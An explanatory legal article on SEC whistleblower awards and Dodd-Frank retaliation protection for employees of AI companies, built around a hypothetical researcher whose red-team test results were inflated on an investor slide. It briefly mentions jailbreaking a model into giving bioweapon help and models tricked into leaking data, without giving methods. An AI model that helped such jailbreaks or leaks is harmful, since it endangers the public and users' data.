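# SEC whistleblower awards and Dodd-Frank retaliation protection for employees of AI companies

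## What does the SEC whistleblower law offer someone who works at an AI company?

Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. 78u-6) is the main US federal law on whistleblowing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the securities laws. Under it, the SEC pays people whose tips help it win large cases, and workers can sue an employer who punishes them for going to the agency. Congress added it in July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Section 21F doesn't mention artificial intelligence, but it matters to people at AI companies because those companies raise money from investors, and a company that lies to its investors may break the securities laws whatever it sells.

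### Securities, and companies public and private

A security is a tradable financial claim, such as a company share, an option to buy shares, or a convertible note (a loan that can later turn into shares). It counts as a security even if no stock exchange lists it. So an engineer paid partly in stock options holds securities, and a venture fund that invests in a start-up in return for shares is buying securities.

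After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and then created the SEC through the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. According to the SEC, one of the two ideas behind these laws is that companies offering securities to the public must tell the truth about their business. The agency investigates suspected violations and brings civil cases, which can end in fines and orders to give up illegal profits. It cannot send anyone to prison, because the Department of Justice handles criminal cases.

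The SEC's investor guide *Public Companies* uses the term for companies that must regularly publish information about their business and finances. A company takes on that duty if it sells securities in a public offering, if its investor base reaches a certain size, or if it registers voluntarily. A private company is one whose shares do not trade publicly and which files no such regular reports. It can still be large and have owners besides its founders. It can raise very large sums from venture funds, other corporations and its own staff without publishing any accounts. Outsiders then have little to check its statements against, which is one reason a tip from inside such a company can be very useful to the SEC.

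### An award and a lawsuit

Section 21F defines a whistleblower as an individual who gives the SEC information about a securities law violation in the way the SEC's rules require. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the information must go directly to the SEC in writing, and it may concern a possible violation that has happened, is happening or is about to happen. Two people can act together as whistleblowers, but a company or campaign group can't be one.

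The law then does two quite different things for such a person.

The law first offers a financial award. When an SEC case ends in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million (a "covered action"), the agency must pay between 10% and 30% of the money collected to the whistleblower or whistleblowers who made the case possible. They must have voluntarily given the SEC original information, meaning information from their own knowledge or analysis that the SEC did not already have from another source. They must normally have sent it on Form TCR, the SEC's form for a tip, complaint or referral. The SEC pays awards from a fund of money collected from people and companies that broke the securities laws.

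The second is a right to sue. An employer may not fire, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a whistleblower, or otherwise treat them worse at work, because of a report that the law protects. This is called retaliation, and a worker who suffers it can sue the employer in federal court without the SEC's permission and without waiting for the SEC to act on the tip.

| | Award | Retaliation lawsuit |
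|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The SEC. A federal appeals court can review a refusal, but not the size of an award within the legal range | A federal district court |
| What the person must show | Original information, given voluntarily and in the required form, that led to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million | A report to the SEC, a reasonable belief that it concerned a possible securities violation, and punishment at work because of it |
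| What the person gains | 10% to 30% of the money collected | The job back with seniority, double back pay with interest, and legal costs |

Suppose that Ruth is a researcher at a private AI company that wants to raise $200 million by selling shares to venture funds. Part of her job is to test whether outsiders can trick the company's model into leaking customers' data. In her tests, the model resisted 61% of the attempts. She then sees that the company has been showing investors a slide that gives the figure as 97%. She also finds an email showing that the executive who prepared the slide had her results at the time. Ruth holds stock options, and she signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined.

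Say Ruth files a Form TCR, the company finds out and fires her, and the SEC looks into her report but decides not to bring a case. She gets no award, because there is no covered action to take a percentage of, but she can still sue the company. Her lawsuit depends on whether she reasonably believed she was reporting a possible violation, and the SEC's decision to drop the matter doesn't settle that. She would also get no award but could still sue if the SEC brought a case and won only $900,000.

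In the opposite case, the SEC wins sanctions of $10 million and collects $6 million, nobody at the company learns who sent the tip, and Ruth keeps her job. She may receive between $600,000 and $1.8 million if nobody else shares the award, but she has no retaliation claim because no one retaliated. An investor who spotted the false figure from outside could also earn an award, since a tipster need not work for the company, but would have no retaliation claim without a job there to lose.

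An employee can also end up with neither. If Ruth complains only to her manager and the company fires her the next day, she cannot sue under Section 21F, because the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that its protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. A whistleblower can also be granted an award and receive no money. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to investigators, pointed them to key witnesses and saved them considerable time. The SEC granted the award but paid nothing, because it had collected no money in the case by then.

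### Why Congress passed it in 2010

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and the act's whistleblower section was heavily influenced by the Madoff scandal, which came to light during the crisis. Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, had for years run a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, had worked this out and given the SEC detailed evidence, but the SEC failed to stop the fraud. When the SEC was drafting its whistleblower rules, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reminded it that its own inspector general had criticized it for failing to act on tips from Markopolos and others (POGO, 2010).

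The SEC already had a reward program, though hardly anyone knew of it. Congress had created it in 1988, and it covered only insider trading, which roughly means trading on secret information in breach of a duty. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the SEC's Bounty Program* (2010) found that the program had paid $159,537 to five people since 1989.

The design explains much of this. A bounty could not exceed 10% of the civil penalty recovered from the insider trader. The SEC had complete discretion over whether to pay, and no court could review its decision. It had no standard application form and did not properly track the applications it received. Bounties covered only insider trading, so Markopolos could not have earned one for his work on Madoff's Ponzi scheme. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, told a House subcommittee in March 2009 that outside insider trading, the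 main reward for a whistleblower was "the good feeling you get of having done something important".

The SEC asked Congress for wider powers, and a House bill of October 2009 proposed rewards in any securities case with sanctions above $1 million. Section 21F kept that threshold and also changed the SEC's role. The agency still chooses the percentage, but under the statute it "shall pay" a whistleblower who meets the conditions, and someone it turns down can go to court.

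Rewards bring in more tips, but they don't make the SEC read them properly, so they don't by themselves fix what went wrong in the Madoff case. The SEC had tips about Madoff for free and lacked the will or the skill to use them. Congress seems to have recognized part of this problem, because it also ordered the SEC to set up a separate whistleblower office and to report to Congress on the program every year. The new program still pays out far more than the old one did. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, a law firm's summary of the agency's figures. That is nearly a thousand times what the old bounty paid out in its first two decades.

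### How the SEC's rules filled in the statute

Section 21F left many details to the SEC, which settled most of them in rules that took effect in August 2011. The main dispute was over whether workers should have to report a problem inside their company before going to the government. The SEC (2011) received more than 240 comment letters on its draft, along with about 1,300 form letters, and described the commenters as sharply divided on this point. It chose to encourage internal reports with incentives rather than require them. Using the company's own reporting channels can raise an award. If a worker reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC also treats the tip as received on the day the company got it.

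The 2011 rules also set different requirements for awards and for protection from retaliation. To seek an award, a person must follow the SEC's filing procedure. To be protected from retaliation, a worker must have a "reasonable belief" that the report concerns a possible violation of securities law. The SEC explained this as a belief that the worker sincerely holds and that a colleague in the same position might reasonably share. The link to securities law must be plausible on its face, but the violation need not be "probable" or "likely", a standard the SEC considered and rejected as too strict. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation, including through a confidentiality agreement.

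The SEC amended its whistleblower rules in September 2020, effective that December. The amendments changed the definition of a whistleblower to fit the *Digital Realty* decision. The 2011 definition had tried to protect some people who reported only to their employer or to another part of government. The amendments also made smaller awards more predictable by adding a presumption in favor of the full 30%, and let the SEC permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims.

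This is slightly awkward for someone in Ruth's position, because the award rules give her a reason to speak to her company first, but Dodd-Frank's retaliation protection doesn't cover her until she has written to the SEC.

### Why AI workers look to a securities law

AI researchers turn to a law about investors because they have few other protections. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default. Congress has legislated by industry and subject, with statutes for railroad workers and for people who process and transport food. Employees in general are protected when they complain about hazards in their own workplace. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud, even if they report it only inside the company, but it mostly covers public companies.

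State law fills some of the gap. LawAI regards California Labor Code section 1102.5 as the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI developers, most of which are headquartered there. It protects workers who report a violation of any law, either to a government agency or within the company. A Californian with a complaint about fraud may therefore already have a good claim under state law. Section 21F expressly preserves a whistleblower's rights under other laws, and it adds the chance of an award and a federal remedy with double back pay. For someone who works at a private AI company in a state with weaker rules, Section 21F may be nearly the only useful statute.

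AI workers began to take an interest in the SEC whistleblower law in 2024, when it came out that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements not to criticize the company or lose equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the company's agreements broke the agency's rule against silencing people who want to report securities violations.

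The letter's signatories complained, however, that ordinary whistleblower protections deal with illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The SEC can't do much about this. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would address part of the complaint. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain that the bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, either to the government or within the company, even if their employer has broken no law. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues still described federal protections of this kind as proposals.

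Until something like it passes, a worker's protection depends largely on what they have found. The SEC says it has no power to act on information outside the securities laws, but it lists false or misleading statements about a company among the things it wants to hear about. If Ruth had learned only that the model leaks data, her claim to federal protection would be uncertain. But she also has a slide with a false number on it, which the company showed to prospective investors when it was seeking $200 million.

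## Why does the law reach an AI company whose shares are not publicly traded?

Section 21F does not list the companies it covers. An award requires a violation of the securities laws, and a retaliation claim requires an employer, but neither requires that the company's shares be publicly traded. A private AI company can violate the securities laws by deceiving investors to raise money.

### The wording of the statutes

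The U.S. Code ties awards to cases that the SEC brings "under the securities laws". The Exchange Act defines "securities laws" as a list of statutes that includes the Securities Act of 1933 and the Exchange Act itself. So a tip about a private company can earn an award if the SEC can sue the company under either act.

The SEC relies mainly on two provisions to pursue lies told to investors. Section 10(b) of the Exchange Act prohibits deception in connection with the purchase or sale of "any security registered on a national securities exchange or any security not so registered", so it covers shares that are not publicly traded. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under that section in 1942, bans false statements of material fact, misleading half-truths and fraudulent schemes. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act bans much the same conduct in the offer or sale of securities. Nisli (2026), discussing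 fraud by AI start-ups, points out that these provisions apply to companies that issue securities, whether public or private. The false statement must be material, which means that a reasonable investor would probably think it important.

The differences between the two provisions matter to a researcher like Ruth, whose company showed investors a figure of 97% when her tests had found 61%. Section 17(a) covers offers as well as sales, so the company may have broken it even if every fund that saw the slide declined to invest. Parts of section 17(a) also require only negligence, whereas section 10(b) requires intent or recklessness. Ruth's email would help prove intent or recklessness because it suggests that the executive had the real results.

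A private company avoids only the registration requirement. Section 5 of the Securities Act requires anyone selling securities to register them with the SEC, which involves publishing a long disclosure document, unless an exemption applies. Section 4 contains the exemption for private sales, and its opening words limit that exemption to section 5, so the ban on fraud still applies.

The securities laws can apply to a private sale of stock, even though it takes place outside the stock market. In *Landreth Timber v. Landreth* (1985), the buyers of a family lumber business sued under these laws, and the sellers argued that the sale of a whole company was not a securities transaction. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the buyers had bought stock, and ordinary stock is a security.

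The anti-retaliation part of Section 21F is even broader on its face. It begins "No employer" and neither defines nor limits "employer". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, specifies companies that have securities registered under the Exchange Act or must file reports under it. Congress amended that part of Sarbanes-Oxley in the Dodd-Frank Act to add the subsidiaries of public companies, so it knew of the narrower wording when it chose broader wording for Section 21F.

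The SEC reads the text the same way. Its web page *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) describes a ban on retaliation by "employers" and does not mention whether they are public. The agency can also enforce the ban itself. It brought its first retaliation case in 2014 against Paradigm Capital Management, a privately held hedge fund adviser.

The law covers every employer in the country, but its reach is limited in practice because a worker's report must concern a possible securities violation. Employees of a bakery with no investors, for example, would have very little to report.

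### Rounds, notes, options and buybacks

Ruth's company wants to sell shares to venture funds. Most start-ups do this under Regulation D, a set of SEC rules that exempt some private sales from registration. The most commonly used, Rule 506, lets a company raise any amount if it sells mainly or only to "accredited" investors, meaning institutions and people with enough wealth, income or financial expertise.

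A company that uses Regulation D is supposed to send the SEC a notice called Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The SEC posts these forms online, where anyone can search them. Each form names the company's executives and directors and lists the exemption it is claiming, the type of security, the date of the first sale, the amount it hopes to raise, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. It doesn't include financial statements or a copy of the pitch, and the SEC doesn't vet the deal before the form appears. If Ruth found a Form D for her company, it would be good evidence that a sale took place and when, but she would still need the slide to show that anyone lied.

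Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, advises workers in *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* that the SEC program may cover a private company that has filed a Form D. The advice is correct but easy to misread, because a worker may have a case even if the company has not filed one.

A form may be missing for several innocent reasons. The company may still be pitching, or may have closed its first sale last week. It may have relied directly on the exemption in section 4, which requires no form, as some companies do to keep a round quiet. Or it may have forgotten to file, which doesn't by itself forfeit the Rule 506 exemption. A company that had no exemption is in a worse position, because it has sold unregistered securities, and the SEC lists unregistered offerings among the conduct it wants reported. The SEC can still pursue fraud in all of these situations.

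Young companies often borrow through convertible notes before they sell shares. The Supreme Court held in *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1990) that a note is presumed to be a security unless it closely resembles certain kinds of consumer or commercial loan, such as a home mortgage. A note that a start-up sells to fund its business, and that investors buy in the hope of profit, is a clear example of a security.

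Then there are the employees. Rule 701 allows a private company to pay staff in shares and options without registering them. If the company issues enough of these within 12 months, it must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. The SEC set that threshold at $10 million in 2018. The same year it fined Credit Karma, then a private financial technology company, $160,000 for issuing about $13.8 million of options without the required information. (The threshold had been $5 million at the time of the grants.)

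An engineer paid in shares or options can be a victim of the fraud she reports. Her position is strongest when she has paid to exercise options after reading a false statement. If a company gives shares to every employee and asks for nothing in return, its lawyers may argue that it hasn't sold anything.

Private companies also arrange tender offers, in which the company or an outside investor offers to buy shares from staff at a set price for a limited time. This may be employees' only chance to sell their shares before a listing. OpenAI's current and former staff reportedly sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. The antifraud rules protect sellers as well as buyers, and section 14(e) of the Exchange Act also prohibits deception in any tender offer, whether or not the shares are listed.

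A company buying back its own shares may mislead sellers by making itself look less valuable than it is. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private maker of skin treatments, and its former chief executive, alleging that the company had bought back shares from employees and other holders at prices it knew were too low. The SEC put the sellers' losses at more than $110 million. An AI company that bought its employees' shares while hiding an investor's much higher offer could face a similar suit.

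### Cases against AI start-ups

The SEC has used these powers against several private AI companies or their founders. Most of the cases involve conventional fraud, with invented customers and revenue, and the AI serves mainly to attract investors.

In June 2024 the SEC (2024) charged Ilit Raz, the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up that claimed to use AI to find job candidates from underrepresented groups. Joonko had already closed by then. Raz allegedly lied about how many customers Joonko had and who they were, the number of candidates on its platform and its revenue, and took at least $21 million from investors. The SEC's *Complaint* (2024) covers a period from at least 2018 to June 2023. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, also charged Raz with securities fraud and wire fraud, and its *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With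 Securities Fraud* put the investments at $27 million.

A larger case involves GameOn, a chatbot company that the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2025) describes as "a private business". According to the SEC's *Alexander C. Beckman and Valerie H. Lau* (2025), its former chief executive, Alexander Beckman, took more than $60 million from investors by inflating the company's finances and commercial success, in a scheme that involved fake financial documents and forged audit reports. The SEC also charged Beckman's wife, Valerie Lau, a lawyer. On the Justice Department's page *U.S. v. Alexander Beckman et al, 25-CR-00012 RFL*, prosecutors told victims that guilty pleas were possible and asked for comments by April 2026. The criminal case is still open, and the next court date is in September 2027.

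Nate, a shopping app, is the case closest to Ruth's, because the alleged lie was about the technology. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million and told investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases on any shopping site without human help. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors alleged that the actual automation rate was essentially zero, and that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing the orders by hand. As Nisli notes, the SEC charged Saniger under sections 17(a) and 10(b) and Rule 10b-5, the same provisions it would use against a company that lied about its sales. *The First Real Test*, an analysis of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, places it in a line of earlier start-up cases such as *SEC v. Perryman*. In that case, the SEC accused the former head of Stimwave, a medical device start-up, of taking about $41 million from investors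 by misrepresenting a nerve-stimulation device.

The most recent case, from August 2026, shows how far a fraud case can fall short of producing a whistleblower award. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people to build a marketplace for AI products. It projected revenue of as much as $250 million by 2024, valued itself at over $200 million, and advertised up to 25 "partnerships" and a waiting list of customers. The SEC alleged that there was no waiting list, that the partnerships weren't enforceable, and that the valuations were the founder's own subjective estimates. GenesisAI sold its shares through crowdfunding and a streamlined public offering, so it had to file more with the SEC than a company that sells only to venture funds. The SEC needed to allege only negligence, under section 17(a)(2).

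The company and its founder, Cheishvili, settled without admitting the allegations. Cheishvili agreed to pay $50,000 of gains, $9,184.53 in interest and a $50,000 penalty. The total is about a ninth of the $1 million needed for a covered action, so nobody can receive an award for it, however good their tip was. Small cases fall short of that threshold. *Artificial intelligence stays in the SEC's cross hairs*, a summary by another law firm, BCLP, includes Destiny Robotics, which raised $141,000 by promising a humanoid household robot.

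The SEC's announcements don't mention whether a whistleblower started any of these cases. In the GenesisAI release, the only outside organization the SEC thanks for its help is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's own regulator. This is weak evidence that no whistleblower was involved, because the SEC must keep whistleblowers' identities confidential and rarely connects a named case with a tip.

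Two employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, helped expose Theranos, the blood-testing company that the SEC charged in 2018 with raising more than $700 million by fraud while it was private. But their complaints about the lab went to health regulators, and Shultz also talked to a newspaper. Under the rule in *Digital Realty*, complaints of that kind would not have brought them within Section 21F.

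Shares in a private AI company are also securities when someone other than the company resells them. In August 2026 the SEC charged Andrew Spaventa and three of his companies with fraud over what it called a $74 million scam (*Andrew Spaventa; The Spaventa Group LLC; TSG Capital Advisors LLC*, 2026). More than 100 salespeople allegedly cold-called people to sell them stakes in companies that had not yet gone public. *Boiler room raised $74 million selling retirees SpaceX, Anduril, Anthropic, and Perplexity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the pitches included two AI developers, Anthropic and Perplexity. The SEC did not accuse the AI companies of wrongdoing.

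### Where the reach runs out

Some securities rules apply only to public companies, or to a group not much larger. Private companies don't have to meet the Exchange Act's requirements for bookkeeping and internal accounting controls. An accountant who finds messy books at a private AI lab hasn't found a securities violation unless the company uses those books to mislead investors.

A retaliation claim under Section 21F can fail if the reported violation is outside the SEC's jurisdiction. In *Nollner v. Southern Baptist Convention* (2012), a man who had worked on a building project in India for the denomination's mission board said that he lost his job for objecting to bribes. A federal court in Tennessee dismissed his Section 21F claim because the SEC enforces the foreign bribery law only against issuers that have registered securities or must file reports, and a church body is not such an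 issuer. A worker who reported that a private AI company had bribed a foreign official would probably lose for the same reason, although the Justice Department could prosecute the company.

Donors to a nonprofit get no share of any profits, so a nonprofit that deceives them is usually not committing securities fraud, though it may be committing another kind of fraud. Reports about a research institute funded by grants therefore mostly fall outside the securities laws. The institute's employees are more likely to be covered if they report another organization. Suppose a nonprofit tests models for AI companies, and an employee tells the SEC that one of those companies gave investors a false account of the results. The report concerns securities, and the nonprofit is still an "employer" if it fires the employee to please the client.

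OpenAI is the best-known combination of a nonprofit and a for-profit company. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it added a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment. OpenAI warned them that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". But even with the cap, they were putting money into a business in the hope of a return, which is roughly the Supreme Court's test for an investment contract, a kind of security under the statute. In February 2024, when OpenAI still had this structure, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC was investigating whether the company had misled its investors.

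OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, and its nonprofit now controls a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. This form changes what directors may do with the business, but the company still issues ordinary stock, and its public purpose does not exempt it from the law against misleading people who buy that stock.

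The law is harder to apply to foreign companies. The Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that section 10(b) applies to securities listed on American exchanges, and to other securities only if they are bought or sold in the United States. A private company's shares are unlisted, so the place of the deal decides whether section 10(b) applies. Weeks later, in the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress gave the SEC broader authority in its own cases, which it can bring if significant steps in the fraud took place in the United States or if conduct abroad had a foreseeable and substantial effect there. A Paris start-up that lied to a California venture fund could well face an SEC case.

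Section 21F might still not protect the company's staff in Paris from being fired for whistleblowing. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), the federal appeals court in New York refused to apply the section's retaliation provision to a Taiwanese employee of the German company's Chinese subsidiary, because nearly everything in the dispute had happened abroad.

Courts have said little about private employers specifically. In *Khaled Asadi v. G.E. Energy (USA), L.L.C*, an early appeals case decided in 2013, the employer was a limited liability company owned by General Electric, which was public. Judge Elrod explained that the employee lost because he had complained only inside the company, and the kind of company played no part in the decision. A private AI company could still ask a court to read a limit into the word "employer", but it would need support from outside the statute's text.

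### Who is still private, and what a listing changes

Two of the largest private AI developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which owns Grok developer xAI, began trading on June 12 after raising about $75 billion, according to Ruwitch's *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market* (2026). Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

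OpenAI is still privately held. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes Altman, its chief executive, calling September an "ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after demand fell short of a more ambitious plan. It had reportedly raised $11 billion by early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Every investor in that round is buying a security, so the antifraud rules apply to whatever OpenAI tells them about its revenue or its models.

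A large company can stay private because of how the law counts its investors. In 2012 Congress set the main limit at 2,000 holders of record, not counting people who received their shares as pay. A company can therefore have thousands of employees with equity without publishing its accounts.

When a company lists its shares, the main change for its workers is that Sarbanes-Oxley begins to apply. The text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* protects an employee who reports suspected mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a suspected breach of any SEC rule, to a supervisor, a member of Congress or a federal agency.

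| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Does Sarbanes-Oxley protect US staff who report fraud only internally? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public since November 2026 | Yes, since it went public |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, public since June 2026 | Yes, if SpaceX includes xAI in its consolidated accounts |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, long public | Yes |
| OpenAI | Private, with a listing expected in the first half of 2027 | Generally not yet |

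Workers also have more to report once a company is listed. The company must publish accounts that its top executives certify, and the rules on books and internal controls start to apply. A listed company usually has more money to pay a penalty, too. Quinn Emanuel cites Nikola, an electric truck maker that went public in 2020 and later agreed to a $125 million penalty over its founder's claims about its technology. Those claims included a video of a truck that seemed to be driving but was rolling down a slope.

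A company can be liable for what it did before going public. If it lied to venture funds in March 2025 and listed in November 2026, the SEC can still bring a case about the private round. The SEC generally has five years to seek penalties and, under a 2021 change in the law, ten years to recover the profits of deliberate fraud. The company may also repeat the false statement in its public offering documents, which would be a new violation with far more victims.

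Protection for workers doesn't apply retroactively as easily. If Ruth's company fires her this year for complaining to her manager and goes public next year, she probably can't use Sarbanes-Oxley, because the law didn't cover the company when it fired her. She would have a much better argument if she made the same complaint about the same slide after the listing, since Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require the fraud to be recent, but by then the venture funds would have paid for their shares.

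## Does a warning about AI safety count as a report of a securities violation?

A safety warning counts if it is also a warning that someone may be misleading investors, as Ruth's is. A colleague who reports only that the model is dangerous has a much weaker claim, however serious the danger. Many real warnings fall between these cases, and workers often have to decide whether to report before they know what investors have been told.

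### What the worker has to believe

A tip need only concern a "possible violation" of the federal securities laws. To sue over retaliation, the worker must have actually believed that the tip concerned a possible violation, and that belief must have been objectively reasonable.

The subjective part requires the worker to sincerely hold the belief. If Ruth had texted a friend that the slide was harmless marketing, the company's lawyers would use the text against her. A grudge against her manager would look bad too, but it wouldn't defeat her claim by itself, because people can report something out of spite and still believe it.

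To meet the objective part of the test, the belief must be one that someone in the same position could reasonably share. Courts take the worker's training into account. In *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), a federal appeals court judged a certified accountant by what an accountant should know about financial reporting. By the same logic, a court would expect Ruth to understand her own test results but wouldn't expect her to know the case law on securities fraud.

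Few Dodd-Frank decisions examine reasonable belief closely, so lawyers draw on cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same phrase. Two of those cases are useful guides for AI workers.

In *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), two in-house lawyers at a slot machine maker suspected that a merger partner had hidden evidence against one of its own valuable patents. They raised the matter internally and lost their jobs. The trial court ruled for the employer, but the appeals court revived their case. It held that the law protects a reasonable but mistaken belief, and that employees don't have to prove fraud before suggesting an investigation.

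In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), an engineer complained that his employer, a large engineering company, was letting fire safety designs through without proper review. That could get people killed, but the federal appeals court in New York rejected his claim because it found that a reasonable person could not connect the designs to fraud on shareholders.

An AI company would cite *Nielsen* against almost any safety researcher. The researcher's best answer is that fire safety reviews were a small part of AECOM's business, whereas a start-up's whole value may depend on a single model. But she would still need to explain how investors were likely to be deceived.

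### Materiality and silence

Under the Supreme Court's test, a false statement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think the truth significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. When the truth concerns an event that might not happen, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) requires courts to weigh how likely the event is against how much it would matter. A 2% chance of an accident that would destroy a $10 billion company could therefore be material, while a 50% chance of a week's delay probably isn't. Courts also tend to dismiss vague praise. "We take safety seriously" is usually too general for an investor to rely on, but "our model resisted 97% of attacks" is specific enough to check.

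In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that saying nothing about a subject does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements. That part does prohibit half-truths. So a company that never mentions safety testing has made no false statement about it, but one that boasts of passing four tests and omits a fifth that it failed may have misled investors. Silence can also be illegal if another rule requires disclosure. Public companies face many such rules and private companies far fewer, although a company that buys back its own shares generally has to disclose important facts to the sellers.

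### Four safety reports

**Investors received false evaluation scores.** A warning about this counts as a report of a securities violation. This is Ruth's case, and the SEC has already brought similar ones against start-up founders who lied about what their AI could do. The company would most likely argue that the slide was true, perhaps because the 97% came from an easier set of attacks than the ones Ruth used. If the slide was true, the SEC might have no case, but Ruth could still have a retaliation claim if her mistake was reasonable.

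Ruth's case is harder to make if the false score appeared only in a technical report on the company's website. Section 10(b) requires a connection with the purchase or sale of a security. Public statements can meet that requirement if investors would be expected to rely on them, and investors in AI companies do read technical reports. Ruth would have a stronger case if she knew that the company had sent the report to a fund.

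A report that a company told investors it followed a safety policy it had dropped usually counts as a report of a securities violation, but this depends on dates and wording. Suppose a company tells investors in May that outside experts test every model before release. If it had ended the outside tests in March, the statement was false. But if it ended them in June, after the funding round had closed, the statement was still true when the investors paid. A promise about future models would be fraudulent only if the company didn't intend to keep it when it made it.

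The SEC's 2023 lawsuit against SolarWinds, a software company, is a fairly close precedent. The SEC sued partly because the company's website described good security practices that its staff allegedly knew it wasn't following. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let that claim proceed. The SEC then used its discretion to drop the whole case in November 2025, so a worker can't count on the agency to pursue a similar claim.

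The company might also argue that investors didn't care about the policy, or would have been pleased to see it dropped because it slowed down releases. The second argument is partly self-defeating, since investors who would have welcomed the news evidently thought it mattered, and a fact that makes a company look more valuable can be material.

**A model is dangerous, but nobody misled investors.** A warning about this doesn't count as a report of a securities violation. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that, with a little jailbreaking (tricking it past its safeguards), the model can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company has not committed securities fraud unless it gave investors a false or incomplete account of the model's risks or had a separate duty to tell them. An employee who reports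 the release to the SEC would face the same problem as the engineer in *Nielsen*.

The answer can change if the company stated in its pitch that its tests had found no dangerous capabilities, because the report then belongs with those about false evaluation scores. Ruth is unusual in having seen both the tests and the pitch, since the people who run safety tests often never see the pitch, and the people who write the pitch may not read the tests.

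**A company hid a serious security breach during a funding round.** An employee who reports this is arguably reporting a securities violation. Suppose intruders copied the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, a month before the round closed. The theft would very probably be material, since the weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns. Whether hiding it was a violation would then depend on what the company told its investors.

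Venture funds often make a company sign a purchase agreement with factual assurances, which may include one about security breaches. If the company signed that assurance after the theft, it made a false statement. It may also have told a half-truth if it warned investors that hackers *could* steal its models. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, Google's parent company, an appeals court held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened. If the documents didn't mention security, the SEC would have a much weaker case against a private company.

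An engineer who discovers the theft probably hasn't read the purchase agreement. She could still reasonably suspect fraud, because investors in a large round normally ask about such incidents, so her retaliation claim may be stronger than the SEC's case. This problem mostly doesn't arise at public companies, because since December 2023 the SEC has required them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, with a narrow exception for national security and public safety.

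### How good is the fit?

Lawyers who represent whistleblowers are optimistic. They argue that many safety failures are also failures to tell investors the truth, because AI companies so often talk about safety, including to investors. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. The SEC doesn't regulate aviation, but it could bring the case because Boeing had publicly said the plane was safe while knowing of a safety problem with its flight control software. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine often jokes that "everything is securities fraud", since almost any corporate disaster can lead to a claim that the company should have told its shareholders about it.

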